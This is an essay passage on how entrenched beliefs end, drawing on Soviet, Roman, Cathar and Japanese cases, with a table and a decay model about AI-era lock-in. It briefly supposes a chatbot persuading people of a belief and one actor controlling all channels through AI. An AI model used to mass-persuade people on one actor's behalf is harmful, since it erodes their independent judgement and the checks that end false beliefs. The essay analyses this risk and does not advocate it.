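States have tried to make beliefs permanent before. From 1948, the Soviet Communist Party backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied Mendel's laws and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Institutes dismissed geneticists who disagreed. But biologists abroad kept working, and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 made his position much harder to defend. Soviet physicists could criticise him because the state needed them for its weapons programme. Lysenko lost his institute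 in 1965, a few months after his protector Nikita Khrushchev fell from power. Evidence, rival experts and a change of leader all contributed, and the evidence and the experts came from people the party did not fully control.

Public agreement can also hide private disbelief. In the 1937 Soviet census, after nearly two decades of official atheism, more than half of the adults who answered a question about religion said they were believers. The government suppressed the results. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that eastern Europe's communist governments had looked stable because people hid their opposition, even from one another. Modest protests in 1989 showed doubters how many others shared their views, and the governments fell within months.

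Enforcement has sometimes succeeded. The Roman Empire adopted Christianity in the fourth century and then banned pagan sacrifice. The old public cults disappeared, and Christianity has lasted for some 1,700 years. In southern France, a crusade and then the Inquisition wiped out the Cathars, a dissenting Christian movement, by the middle of the fourteenth century.

A resistant belief may survive in name while its content changes. The Christianity that Rome adopted has since divided into Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches that disagree about much of it. Japan banned Christianity in 1614, and families near Nagasaki kept it in secret, without priests, for about 250 years. Their prayers changed as they were passed down, and some communities declined to rejoin the Catholic Church when they could.

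These cases are imperfect guides to AI. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years, so some people alive at its end could still remember life before it. Past regimes could punish people for what they said but had no easy way to change what they thought. The collapse of a belief that people only pretended to hold is weak evidence about whether a belief would collapse if a patient, well-informed chatbot had persuaded people to accept it.

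### Which safeguards would still work

Rival persuaders, new generations, new evidence, splits and outside pressure have all helped to end dominant beliefs. These causes depend on different conditions, so a change that removes one may leave others in place.

| What ends a belief | If carriers neither die nor forget | If one actor controls the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Rival persuaders | Still work on carriers who listen | Fail, because nobody hears them |
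| New generations | Fail, unless many newcomers arrive | Weakened, because the young hear only one view |
| New evidence | Still works on carriers who can update | Works only for what people observe for themselves |
| Splits within a creed | Mostly stop if carriers check their copies against the original | Mostly stop while the controlling actor stays united |
| Pressure from outside | Still works | Fails if the control is worldwide |

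An AI system that remembers every argument can still accept a better one, and its operator can retrain it. If systems retell a belief to one another, the belief may also drift, as a news article did when chains of models lost most of its details. Systems that reread a stored original would avoid this drift.

If one actor controlled what everybody hears, a belief could spread with much less recruitment by ordinary believers. Suppose the actor converts nonbelievers at a rate of 0.5 a year, while believers correct their own error at rate c and die at rate m. The share of believers then settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + c + m). If the actor loses control and nobody spreads the belief any longer, the share falls at rate c + m.

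| Yearly correction rate | Lifespan | Share of believers under control | Half gone after control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 adult years | 97% | 42 years |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% | Never |
| 1% | 60 adult years | 95% | 26 years |
| 1% | Unlimited | 98% | 69 years |
| 10% | 60 adult years | 81% | 6 years |
| 10% | Unlimited | 83% | 7 years |

While the control lasts, immortality adds only two or three percentage points to the share of people who hold the belief. The belief would be common either way, and how long it stayed common would depend mostly on how long the actor kept control and wanted people to hold it. Only the second row describes an absorbing state. It requires that nobody dies and nobody ever works out the truth alone, and a correction rate of 1% a year is enough to prevent it.
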